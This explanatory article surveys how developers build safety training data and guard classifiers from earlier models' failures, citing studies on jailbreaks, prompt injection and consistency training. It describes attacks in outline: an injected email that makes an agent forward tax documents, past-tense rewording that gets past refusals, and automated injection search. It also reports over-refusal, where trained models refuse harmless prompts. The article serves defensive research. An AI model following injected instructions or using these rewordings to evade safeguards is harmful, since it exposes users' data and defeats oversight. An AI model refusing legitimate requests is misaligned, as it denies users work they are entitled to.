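# Safety training data built from weaker models' failures, and what it misses

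## How safety data is built from earlier models' failures

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, to decline certain requests, such as help with a weapon or with breaking into someone's computer. Users and researchers always find some ways around this training, and developers record the successful attacks and use them to prepare the next model. Failure-derived data consists of training or test examples that developers collect from attacks that worked on earlier models, or from those models' own misconduct, such as deceiving a user or cheating on a task when nobody had attacked them.

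The two most important kinds of attack here are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model with an input meant to make it produce content its developers trained it to refuse, often by presenting the forbidden request as fiction or role-play. In a prompt injection, someone else attacks the user by hiding an instruction in a document, web page or tool output, which the model reads and wrongly obeys. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives the example of an email that tells an AI agent to forward sensitive tax documents to a stranger. When the user asks the agent to summarise unread mail, the agent opens the email and forwards the documents.

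### One turn of the cycle

Google DeepMind's work on its Gemini models illustrates the whole procedure. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) began with simulated conversations that gave Gemini 2.0 tools such as email or a calendar and a private fact about the user, such as a passport number. Automated attack programs then planted instructions in the content the model fetched, measured how close each wording came to working, and revised it. An attack counted as a success only if the model called the tool that sent out the private information.

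The researchers fed the successful injections to another program, which wrote many thousands of variants for new situations. To get a correct answer for each, they ran the attack again with a warning added to the model's input and kept only the responses in which the attack failed and the model did what the user had asked. Each attacked conversation, paired with its safe answer, became a training example for Gemini 2.5. They then tested the new model on 1,799 stored prompts. The injections in these prompts had worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and worked 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, although attacks newly fitted to Gemini 2.5 succeeded far more often.

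Success was easy to judge in that case, because the passport number either leaked or didn't. Jailbreaks have no such clear test. Researchers usually report the results of red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults) as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of harmful goals, for which an attack works. They define "works" in very different ways. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. They then ran eight common evaluators on the same 1,040 responses, taken from two models under one attack. The success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two evaluators disagreed about which model was more vulnerable.

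OpenAI's moderation classifier, one of the evaluators, flagged 34 responses from one model that the human annotator had not counted as successes. A simple phrase search identified 32 of them as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. A developer who recorded those refusals as failures would train the next model against correct behaviour.

### What developers do with the records

Refusal training is further training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests, including disguised ones. The developer pairs each harmful prompt with a suitable refusal and adjusts the model until it tends to produce that answer. The developer also includes harmless prompts, because the model can otherwise learn to refuse everything. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) used 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 4,700 harmless ones with helpful answers.

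Developers often reuse safety data from one model generation in the next. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers started with the safety examples used for the model's predecessor, A.X K1. They revised the safety specifications, labelled a larger pool of English and Korean prompts and generated new examples. The resulting 79,247 safety examples make up 0.88% of the examples in the fine-tuning set.

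A guard classifier is a separate model that labels prompts or responses as harmful or harmless so that the service can block the harmful ones. Its false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs it misses, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it wrongly flags. At a false positive rate of 1%, a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day wrongly flags 10,000 of them. Moving the classifier's threshold usually lowers one rate and raises the other, so a false negative rate means little without the corresponding false positive rate.

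Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) point out in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* that developers can update a small classifier much more often than a leading language model, which is slow and expensive to retrain. The language model's safety training may therefore lag months behind the latest jailbreaks. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that check the model's internal activity for signs of cyber abuse. It also extended its safeguards to cover more of the universal jailbreaks (ones that work with almost any harmful request) that automated red-teaming had found.

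Developers also use old failures to build tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of prompts that the company collected from automated attackers it had told to jailbreak past GPT models. OpenAI notes that the older models score badly on this set because the attackers wrote the prompts to beat them. A year earlier, OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on a known collection of jailbreaks after removing the examples that all its models, including the older GPT-4o, consistently handled safely. Selecting prompts this way makes a test harder and more informative about past weaknesses, but the score doesn't measure how often a model errs in ordinary use.

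### Crowdworkers and forums

The practice is older than ChatGPT. In 2021 researchers released Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a set of about 5,000 conversations in which people provoked small chatbots into offensive replies. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) used a classifier trained on those conversations to judge the replies of a much larger chatbot. That chatbot was a version of Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Gopher itself generated the attacks. The largest chatbot in the 2021 dataset had 2.7 billion parameters, so researchers were already using small models' failures to define what counted as a failure in a model about a hundred times larger.

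Anthropic then collected attacks by hand and on a larger scale. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 crowdworkers make 38,961 attacks. At each turn of the conversation, the worker picked the more harmful of two possible replies. The researchers used those pairs to train a preference model, which scores replies for harmlessness, and used its scores to select or reinforce safer answers in other models. The pairs came from attacks on a model whose only protection was a prompt asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless. Among the models trained by reinforcement learning, larger ones were harder to attack than smaller ones, while the unprotected models showed no such trend.

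The paper reports several weaknesses in its attack data. Workers rated about 35% of their own attacks as successful, but when other people reviewed a sample, agreement was low (a kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect). About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and a few padded their output by filling in a template. The models had learned some Python, but nobody tried to get them to write harmful code. Anthropic staff knew that asking a model to play a malevolent character worked as an attack, but the released dataset contained no such attacks.

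After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, users began to share jailbreaks, many of them role-play prompts, on Reddit, Discord and websites where visitors could vote for the ones that worked. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of these jailbreaks in *Do Anything Now*. They gathered 15,140 prompts from 14 sources, covering December 2022 to December 2023, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, mainly from users' own tags. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly. The five most effective jailbreaks each got GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer 95% of forbidden questions, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

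Those models and the numbers are long obsolete, but the collections stayed in use. Piet and colleagues drew on the same forum material for their dated set of jailbreaks. Programs now do much of the attacking. In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models, which could break nearly all of them up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write prompt injections for training GPT-5.6.

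### Three ways the past can be weaker

Talk of data from "weaker" systems runs together three different things, and each leaves its own gap.

If the attackers were weak, the dataset lacks attacks they could not think of or did not bother to try. This is why the attacks written by Anthropic's crowdworkers left out harmful code. OpenAI found a similar gap when it trained an automated attacker against its browsing agent and the attacker found strategies that were missing from both the company's human red-teaming and outside reports.

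The earlier model may have been weak, and the data includes only failures it was capable of. A model that cannot follow an elaborate instruction cannot follow an elaborate malicious one either, so that attack does not appear in the data. Shi and colleagues found that models with better instruction-following were in some cases easier to attack, and they warn against mistaking incapacity for security. Using a stronger attacker does not fully solve this problem, because however well GPT-Red searches for attacks on GPT-5.5, it can record only failures that GPT-5.5 is capable of.

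A weaker model may also have written the correct answers that the new model learns to imitate. These answers can cause problems even when the attacks are new and strong. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, distinguish two effects. Capability staleness is the loss of quality from training a model on answers written by an older, weaker one. Specification staleness comes from answers that follow a policy the developer has since changed, and it can occur even when the old model was excellent. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI made such a change when it moved from refusal training for o3 to training GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits. Training a later model on flat refusals from the o3 period would move it back towards the old policy. A test that only counts successful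 attacks would detect neither effect, because a model can resist every attack in the set while giving worse or outdated answers. Shi and colleagues guarded against the loss of quality by keeping their corrective answers close to what the model would normally produce.

### How a total can worsen while the detector stays the same

A single miss rate for a guard classifier is an average over different types of attack:

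overall miss rate = sum over attack types of (share of that type × miss rate on that type)

The shares are shares of all harmful inputs. The formula applies equally to a model with refusal training, if a "miss" means that it complied. Take a classifier that meets three types of attack in two successive years, with figures invented for illustration:

| Attack type | Miss rate | Share, year 1 | Share, year 2 |
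|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 1% | 80% | 50% |
| Encoded text | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Long conversations | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| **Overall miss rate** | | **2.4%** | **5.7%** |

The classifier misses more than twice as much in the second year because the mix has moved towards attacks it always handled badly, though it has not become worse at handling any kind of prompt. Piet and colleagues also assume that the mix of prompts may shift over time while the right label for any given prompt stays the same. They found that a fixed detector missed more real jailbreaks from 2023 as the months passed.

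A new type of attack can also raise the overall miss rate. Suppose a type absent from the training data makes up a tenth of attempts and the classifier misses 60% of them, while the other types keep their year 1 proportions among the rest. The overall miss rate then rises from 2.4% to about 8.2%.

Attackers can also switch to the types of attack that the classifier misses most often. If they all use long conversations, the overall miss rate becomes 20%, and if they all use the new type, it becomes 60%. At worst, the overall miss rate equals the highest rate in the table. This can happen without anyone studying the defence. Piet and colleagues describe how users discover a jailbreak, promote it, and adopt it in large numbers once it succeeds, so ordinary copying shifts attacks towards whatever the classifier misses.

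The same arithmetic limits what can be concluded from a stored test set, because the mix of attacks in it depends on the people or programs that wrote them. When 50 prolific workers supply most of the attacks, the average result mostly reflects the kinds of attacks those workers tend to write.

### A general rule or a list of tricks

How much this matters depends on what a model learns from old failures. A jailbreak usually disguises a familiar harmful request in an unfamiliar way. The model may learn a general rule, to attend to the request itself, which would let it handle disguises it has never seen. Irpan and colleagues explicitly aim for this by training the model to answer a disguised prompt as it would answer the plain one. But the model may instead learn to recognize only the specific disguises in its training data, in which case a new one would still work.

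Shen and colleagues found early evidence that a safeguard can block many known jailbreaks but miss reworded versions. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, the success rates of about 71% of the collected jailbreaks fell below 0.1. The researchers then reworded the most effective ones. Changing 10% of the words raised their success rate from 0.477 to 0.857. Nobody outside OpenAI knew what the new safeguard was, so the result may reflect a crude filter more than the limits of refusal training.

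Recent results give the rule more support. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) tested a defence that selects and rescales some of the model's attention heads, the components that relate one part of a text to another. When the harmful training examples were all plain requests without jailbreaks, the defended model still rejected an average of 96.44% of attacks. Adding two families of jailbreak to the training raised the average to 96.58%. The defence could still do badly on one family of attacks despite these high averages. Gemini 2.5's improvement on stored injections also extended to five tools left out of its adversarial training, which memorisation alone would hardly explain.

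OpenAI included a check of this kind in its tests of GPT-6 Astra. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak sets came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, and the model still refused at high rates. It also resisted attackers that adjust their approach over several turns better than earlier models did. OpenAI had kept these attackers out of training too and describes them as quite different from those it trained on, but they came from its own red-teaming exercises, and outside attackers may not resemble them.

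## Refusal training on old attacks and old answers

Whether a model learns a general rule or a list of tricks depends partly on what its training rewards. In supervised training, the developer gives the model a prompt and an answer to imitate. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training adjusts its parameters so that the tokens of the given answer become more probable. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is for each example:

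loss = − sum over answer tokens of log p(token | prompt and earlier answer tokens)

The developer can compute this loss only for prompts in the dataset, so it doesn't show how the model will respond to a disguised request that isn't there. The loss also rewards the model for reproducing everything about the answer, including its tone, its errors and the policy behind it. Old safety data can therefore train a new model poorly because of either its attacks or its answers.

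Preference training uses two answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains the chatbot to write answers that score well with a preference model like Anthropic's. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the scoring model. It adjusts the chatbot to increase this difference, relative to its value before training:

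log p(better answer | prompt) − log p(worse answer | prompt)

Preference training can pair a refusal, as the better answer, with the harmful reply that the jailbreak produced, as the worse one. Supervised training uses the attack but not the harmful reply.

Preference-trained models have looked much more resistant to attack than models with only supervised training, though the evidence is old and doesn't isolate the cause. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) studied open models from 2023 and 2024. Their main attack searches for a string of tokens that gets a model to comply when added to a harmful request. They measured how much the string raised the attack success rate, which is the share of 25 harmful instructions that drew a reply a guard classifier judged harmful. After 100 search steps, the rate had not risen for two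 preference-trained models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Starling 7B, but it had risen by at least 40 percentage points for the models with only supervised training.

One of those supervised models was trained on Llama 2 7B Chat's own answers. It appeared almost as safe as the preference-trained models on ordinary safety benchmarks, but the search broke it within a few steps. This suggests that developers who train a new model on an older model's replies may not pass on its resistance to attacks.

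The contrast between supervised and preference training is less certain. In the study's only like-for-like comparison, Meade and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model twice on the same data, once with supervised training and once with DPO, and both versions gave way to attacks equally fast. The researchers suspect that the model or the dataset was too small for DPO to work properly, and they caution that data and scale may matter as well as the method. Several of the more robust models had also gone through extensive human red-teaming.

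### Attacks that nobody collected

An obvious remedy for poor coverage is to collect more kinds of attack. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (*WILDTEAMING at Scale*, 2024) looked for them in two public collections of real chatbot conversations. They took the prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged and kept about 16,850 that drew harmful replies from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of these and defined 35 jailbreak tactics, such as role-play. GPT-4 then labeled the rest and named any new tactics it found. It recorded about 105,000 uses of tactics, which the researchers clustered into 5,688 distinct tactics.

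Older safety data was far less varied. A sample of 500 prompts from Anthropic's crowdworker data contained 66 distinct tactics, while 666 prompts from Shen and colleagues' forum collection contained 510. The crowdworkers' prompts used fewer than two tactics each on average, compared with more than six in the prompts from real conversations.

Jiang and colleagues then had language models combine harmful requests with two to seven of the tactics. The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 prompts with answers. It also contains plain harmful requests, harmless questions that resemble them, and harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on general instructions plus different kinds of safety data. In the table, attack success is the share of harmful prompts the model complied with.

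| Safety data added | Attack success, WildJailbreak test | Attack success, forum jailbreaks | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Older public datasets | 67.7% | 27.3% | 0.4% |
| WildJailbreak, plain prompts only | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| WildJailbreak, harmful prompts only | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| WildJailbreak, all four kinds | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

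Training on the older public datasets, which included Anthropic's attacks and forum jailbreaks, cut the success of forum jailbreaks by more than half but barely affected the newly mined tactics. Training only on plain requests also gave little protection against disguised ones. *AttentionSwitch* reported a far better result for a defence trained only on plain requests, but that defence works on selected attention heads, whereas the training here was ordinary fine-tuning of a much older model.

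The 1.7% in the last row makes the new dataset look more effective than it is, because the same process produced both the training and test prompts. Forum jailbreaks came from outside that process, and 14.0% of them still worked. When trained without the harmless examples, the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, and it also did worse on the forum jailbreaks. Perhaps it had learned to react to the style of WildJailbreak's attacks rather than to the harm in the request.

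Even thousands of tactics can leave out a simple one. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had a language model reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. They allowed 20 attempts at each request and counted a success if GPT-4 judged any reply unsafe. Compared with direct requests, the attack success rate rose from 1% to 88% on GPT-4o, from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 0% to 27% on Llama 3 8B. Rewording in the future tense worked less well, perhaps because the training data contained more hypothetical requests or because questions about history seem more innocent.

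These models are now old, but one comparison from the study shows how a developer can protect a model against a known attack and leave it vulnerable to an unfamiliar one. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried token strings that earlier researchers had optimised against another model, Vicuna. With Llama 3 70B as a second judge, the strings were rated successful on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. By the same judge's ratings, past-tense rewording worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% of requests to GPT-4o.

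The past-tense gap was easy to close once someone had found it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on 50 other requests. When refusals made up 5% of the training mix, attack success fell from 74% to zero, but the model also refused 22% of borderline harmless requests, up from 3%. With 2% refusals, it refused 6% of those borderline requests, and 24% of attacks succeeded.

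Past-tense rewording still works some of the time, too. *PAST2HARM* (2026) applied it to models that handle both images and text and reported a 26% success rate against GPT-Image-2 with only two attempts.

### Training Gemini on a wider range of attacks

Google ran into the coverage problem in its work on prompt injection. Shi and colleagues call it natural to train each new version of a model on attacks that worked against earlier versions. They doubt this is enough when people write the attacks by hand, because handwritten attacks cover so few of the possibilities that the model may fail on an unseen attack even in a familiar scenario. Google's first successful injections against Gemini were handwritten, and the team soon found that people could not keep up with model development.

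The researchers therefore varied both the attacks and the situations. Google used three search programs to find injections, then generated training variants from them. One program revised its wording using feedback from a critic model, another grew and pruned a tree of rewordings, and the third searched over strings of random tokens. The simulated conversations differed in topic, in the tools available to Gemini and in the private data at risk. Google also added reinforcement learning to the supervised training on safe answers. The model's general ability did not visibly decline. At its launch, it scored about as high as other leading models on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers.

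The stored injections, which succeeded 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, came from attacks on Gemini 2.0. Shi and colleagues then reran the three search programs directly against Gemini 2.5. The attack success rate in the next table is the share of held-out conversations in which each program's best injection got the model to send out the user's passport number.

| Tool and search program | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
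|---|---|---|
| Email, tree of rewordings | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, critic model | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, random tokens | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, tree of rewordings | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, critic model | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, random tokens | 98.6% | 0% |

Averaged over the six rows, the attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%. Much of the drop came from the random-token search, whose success rate collapsed. The average for the two programs that write ordinary language fell only from 91% to 62%, and Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater general capability probably limited the improvement there.

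The adversarial training included the email tool but not the calendar tool. Tree search's success rate fell by nearly half on email but barely fell on the calendar, where it found its best injection in 2,160 queries, half as many as it needed against Gemini 2.0. The other two programs revealed no such weakness on the calendar tool. The stored test had also used only tools absent from the adversarial training, yet the model had looked fairly safe on it. Shi and colleagues write that without the adaptive tests they "would have incorrectly concluded" that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is. Adaptive attackers have since exposed similar gaps in published defences such as Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign.

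An adaptive test does not always produce more successful attacks. The team also tried eight defences that do not change the model's parameters, such as filters and added instructions, against each of the three programs. In 16 of the 24 combinations, attacks fitted to the defence did at least as well as attacks fitted to the undefended model. In the other eight they did worse, probably because the defence gave the search program a poor signal while leaving the model vulnerable. A developer who wants a realistic estimate has to run both kinds of test and use the worse result.

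The figures for Gemini 2.5 may still be too favourable, because the programs that tested the model also supplied its training attacks. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and say they cannot quantify the protection against other attack methods. They also tested only attacks that try to make the model take a single extra action, whereas agents in real use can take long sequences of actions.

In the hardest case, tree search on the calendar, a simple warning worked better than adversarial training. The researchers placed the warning after the retrieved content, telling the model not to reveal private information. With it, the attack succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0. Against Gemini 2.5, the warning cut the success rate from 94.6% to 6.2%, so most of the available protection was still missing after adversarial training. The warning has drawbacks, since users sometimes want an agent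 to share private details with someone they trust.

### Answers that have aged

Even when the attacks in a training set are new, the answers paired with them can suffer from capability staleness or specification staleness. Irpan and colleagues propose to avoid both with consistency training, in which the model supplies its own answers. If a model refuses a plain request but complies with a disguised version, its refusal can serve as the training answer for the disguised version.

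The simpler version matches outputs. The developer takes a plain prompt, lets the current model answer it, and then trains the model to give the same answer to the disguised prompt. This method, bias-augmented consistency training, minimises the supervised loss given earlier:

loss = − sum over disguised prompts of log p(answer to the plain prompt | disguised prompt)

If the developer changes the policy and retrains the model to follow it, the next set of answers will also follow the new policy, provided the model does so on plain prompts. This removes specification staleness without anyone rewriting the dataset.

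Activation consistency training tries to match what happens inside the model before it starts to answer. As the model processes a prompt, each layer updates a vector of numbers for every token, known as the residual stream. The method makes these vectors for the disguised prompt resemble those for the plain one by minimising a squared distance:

loss = average over layers l and positions t of ‖h(l, t, disguised prompt) − h₀(l, t, plain prompt)‖²

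Here h is the vector in the model during training, and h₀ is the vector in the original model, which stays fixed. The average covers only the text at the end that both prompts share, because training on all positions was unstable. The formula doesn't include any answers, so the training doesn't depend on answers that could become outdated.

Irpan and colleagues had reason to expect this to work. When they copied the plain prompt's activations into Gemma 2 2B as it read the altered prompt, the model avoided sycophancy (choosing a wrong answer because the user suggested it) 86% of the time, up from 49%.

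They then trained four open Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode turned off, to resist such suggestions. For comparison, they also trained each model on answers GPT-3.5 Turbo had written for an earlier study. After training on the GPT-3.5 Turbo answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it resisted wrong suggestions slightly less often than before. After training on its own answers, its accuracy was 89.1% and its resistance rose from 86.0% to 89.2%.

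The harm varied between models. Training on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers left both of Gemma 2 27B's scores almost unchanged, although training on Gemma's own answers raised its resistance by nearly ten points. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were outdated in both policy and quality, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

### A mixed result on jailbreaks

For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues took harmful requests from a public benchmark and disguised them in several ways, including role-play and burying the request in a long list of harmless ones. They kept only cases where the model refused the plain request but complied with the disguised one, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. They measured attack success as the share of disguised harmful prompts that the tested model fulfilled, as judged by another model.

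Matching outputs cut the attack success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests that the researchers disguised with a mix of familiar and unseen jailbreaks. On a separate set of human-labelled jailbreaks, the rate fell from 47.2% to 8.4%. Matching activations was much less effective on ClearHarm, where 52.2% of attacks still worked. DPO, which trained the model to prefer its refusal over its harmful reply, lowered the rate to 3.5%. On this newer and much larger model, preference training and supervised training gave about the same protection.

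Output matching also made Gemini 2.5 Flash refuse more harmless prompts. Its refusal rate rose from 1.9% to 26.9% on a sample of WildJailbreak's harmless jailbreak-style prompts, and from 10.5% to 22.1% on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Each test had only about a hundred prompts or fewer, all chosen to look suspicious, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. Irpan and colleagues also left out the harmless lookalike prompts that developers normally add to training data. In WildJailbreak's experiments, adding these cut wrong refusals from 54.4% to 1.6%, so much of the increase may be avoidable.

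The older answers in this experiment came from the previous model generation (Gemma 2 for Gemma 3, and Gemini 2.0 Flash for Gemini 2.5 Flash). Training on them did not give consistently worse results than training on fresh answers.

| Model | ClearHarm attack success, older answers | ClearHarm attack success, own answers | Harmless prompts answered, older answers | Harmless prompts answered, own answers |
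|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.9% | 33.7% | 81.9% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.1% | 11.0% | 69.9% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.2% | 2.9% | 87.5% | 73.1% |

For every model, training on whichever set of answers, old or new, made it block more attacks also made it wrongly refuse more of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. The two sets may only have left the models at different points on the same trade-off between blocking attacks and answering harmless prompts, in which case neither set was better. The models trained on older answers always scored lower on MMLU, but only by 0.5 to 1.6 points.

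Irpan and colleagues suggest that one generation may be too short a gap for capability staleness to show, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo was far behind Gemini 2.5 Flash. That is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in task, data and how they measured quality. These results give developers little reason to worry about reusing last year's refusals, but more reason to worry if a dataset has passed through several generations without anyone rewriting the answers, especially if it includes informative answers as well as short refusals.

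### When the answers come from a different model

Age may not be the main trouble with borrowed answers. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, argue that any answer which the new model would not itself have written can disturb its habits of reasoning. They measure the disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Suppose a safety filter accepts only some answers to a prompt. For any set of acceptable training answers:

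KL(training answers, model) = −log(share of the model's own answers that pass) + KL(training answers, model's own passing answers)

The developer cannot avoid the first term without changing the filter. The last term is zero only if the training answers follow the same distribution as the model's own acceptable answers. The formula does not include the age or size of the model that wrote the training answers, so a strong, recent teacher can score badly. A small divergence does not guarantee good performance, and the argument needs experimental support.

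Lee and colleagues told each model that a prompt was harmful, let it write a refusal with its own reasoning, filtered the results and trained the model on them without the hint. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 45.0% on four reasoning tests before this training and 44.0% after it. SafeChain and STAR-1, two public datasets that rely on larger models for their answers, lowered the average to 39.9% and 41.7% respectively. Both datasets changed the 4-billion-parameter model's reasoning average by no more than about half a point, but SafeChain raised its share of harmful replies on one benchmark from 8.3% to 41.2%.

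Answers from a stronger model can also weaken preference training. *More is Less* (2025) found that models resisted jailbreaks best when they wrote both answers in each preference pair. Using a stronger model's reply as the preferred answer significantly reduced safety, although the training loss fell quickly. The proposed explanation is that the model learns to spot superficial differences between the two writers' styles, which can lower the loss without teaching it what makes an answer safe.

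*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that adding more standard refusal data moved a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model further from its original answers and lowered its accuracy in mathematics. Raising the share of examples rewritten to match the model's own style reduced both effects. Irpan and colleagues leave open whether capability staleness comes from weak answers or from unfamiliar ones. These later results suggest that unfamiliarity causes at least part of it.

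### Fresh answers to disguises that people supply

Training a model on answers it wrote itself can also do damage. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, applied output matching to three open models. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, fell to single-digit accuracy on tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following. It had written every training answer itself, so stale answers cannot explain the drop.

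Han and colleagues blame output matching's fixed set of answers, which the model writes once before training and then memorises. In their alternative, the model writes a new answer to the disguised prompt at every training step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain prompt, scores each token of that answer, and the model is trained to match those scores. This preserved much more of gpt-oss-20b's ability than output matching did. Both methods blocked nearly all of a fixed set of jailbreaks. The researchers then trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. Output matching let through about 12% of these attacks on Qwen3 4B and 4% on Qwen3 8B, compared with 0% and 1% for the new method.

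All these methods rely on the model's behaviour on the plain prompt. If the model complies with a plain harmful request, consistency training can teach it to comply with the disguised versions too, so Irpan and colleagues filtered out such cases. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites Africa and Mani's finding that consistency training can worsen existing misalignment.

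People also still have to supply the plain prompts and the ways of disguising them. Training on one disguise can sometimes protect a model against others like it. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, studied an attack that feeds a model harmless biographical facts until it adopts the identity of the person they describe. Using output matching to train Gemma 3 27B to ignore such facts about one historical tyrant stopped it from adopting any of 43 other identities. They also found that output matching on jailbreaks alone reduced sycophancy.

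Other threats were harder to prevent. When users repeatedly rejected a model's answers, it began to produce replies that resembled distress, and all three methods that match internal activity made this worse. Output matching nearly eliminated it, but only after Gautam and colleagues built training examples from that situation. Consistency training can keep the training answers current as long as the model behaves well on plain prompts, but someone still has to think of an attack, such as asking a question in the past tense, before it can be added to the training set.

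## Why classifiers trained on known attacks miss new ones

Guard classifiers also depend on having the right attacks in their training data. The label on a training example doesn't indicate what makes the prompt harmful, so if the harmful examples share some irrelevant property, such as a layout or a turn of phrase, the classifier can score well by detecting that property. It will then miss harmful prompts that lack the property and flag harmless prompts that have it.

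### How developers build a guard

Many guards are language models that read a text and write a label. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's researchers trained one such family. They wrote a policy with nine categories of unsafe content, collected sample prompts for each, and had language models write many more. Several Qwen models then voted on the label for each example. The team fine-tuned its guards on the resulting 1.19 million prompts and replies, using the same kind of supervised training that teaches refusals, but with labels as the answers to imitate.

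The team checked the votes against a small set of human labels and got an F1 score above 0.9. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that the guard flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The team also paired unsafe prompts with safe ones of the same form, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake, to discourage the guard from relying on wording.

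A probe is a much smaller classifier that reads the chatbot's internal activations instead of the text. The developer runs labelled prompts through the chatbot, saves the activation vector h from one layer at one token, and fits a weight for each number in the vector:

probability that the prompt is malicious = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The chatbot computes h anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Researchers hoped that h would already represent harmfulness in a way that generalizes to unfamiliar prompts.

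### Learning the wording

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes can detect harmful requests from datasets they weren't trained on. Using seven open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, the researchers trained probes to separate one set of harmful requests from one set of ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-back prompts from those two sets, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two unseen sets, AdvBench and HarmBench.

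The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these requests, which they should have passed if they had learned to detect harm itself. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing of the innocent requests, the probes correctly passed at least 83%. They had evidently learned a good deal about how harmful test questions are usually phrased.

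This mistake was easy to make because the training data had only one harmful dataset and one harmless one, so any consistent difference between them predicted the label perfectly. A developer would normally combine many sources, and a cue that works in one may fail in another. It is harder to determine whether a broad collection solves the problem.

### Holding out a whole dataset

Fomin (2026) tested this in *When Benchmarks Lie* with 18 public datasets containing 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The datasets covered plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract a secret password, and harmless material such as business emails from the energy company Enron. Most of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier could often predict a prompt's label by recognizing which dataset it came from.

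The usual way to test a classifier is to shuffle all the prompts, train on most of them and test on the rest. Every source then appears in both training and testing, so recognizing the source helps the classifier score well. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the researcher removes one dataset, trains on all the others, tests on the missing one, and repeats this for each dataset. Researchers in other areas of machine learning already used this method, but Fomin found that those studying prompt attacks had not adopted it. He merged two very similar password datasets, which left 17 rounds of testing.

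He compared the two methods by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUC does not depend on the developer's blocking threshold.

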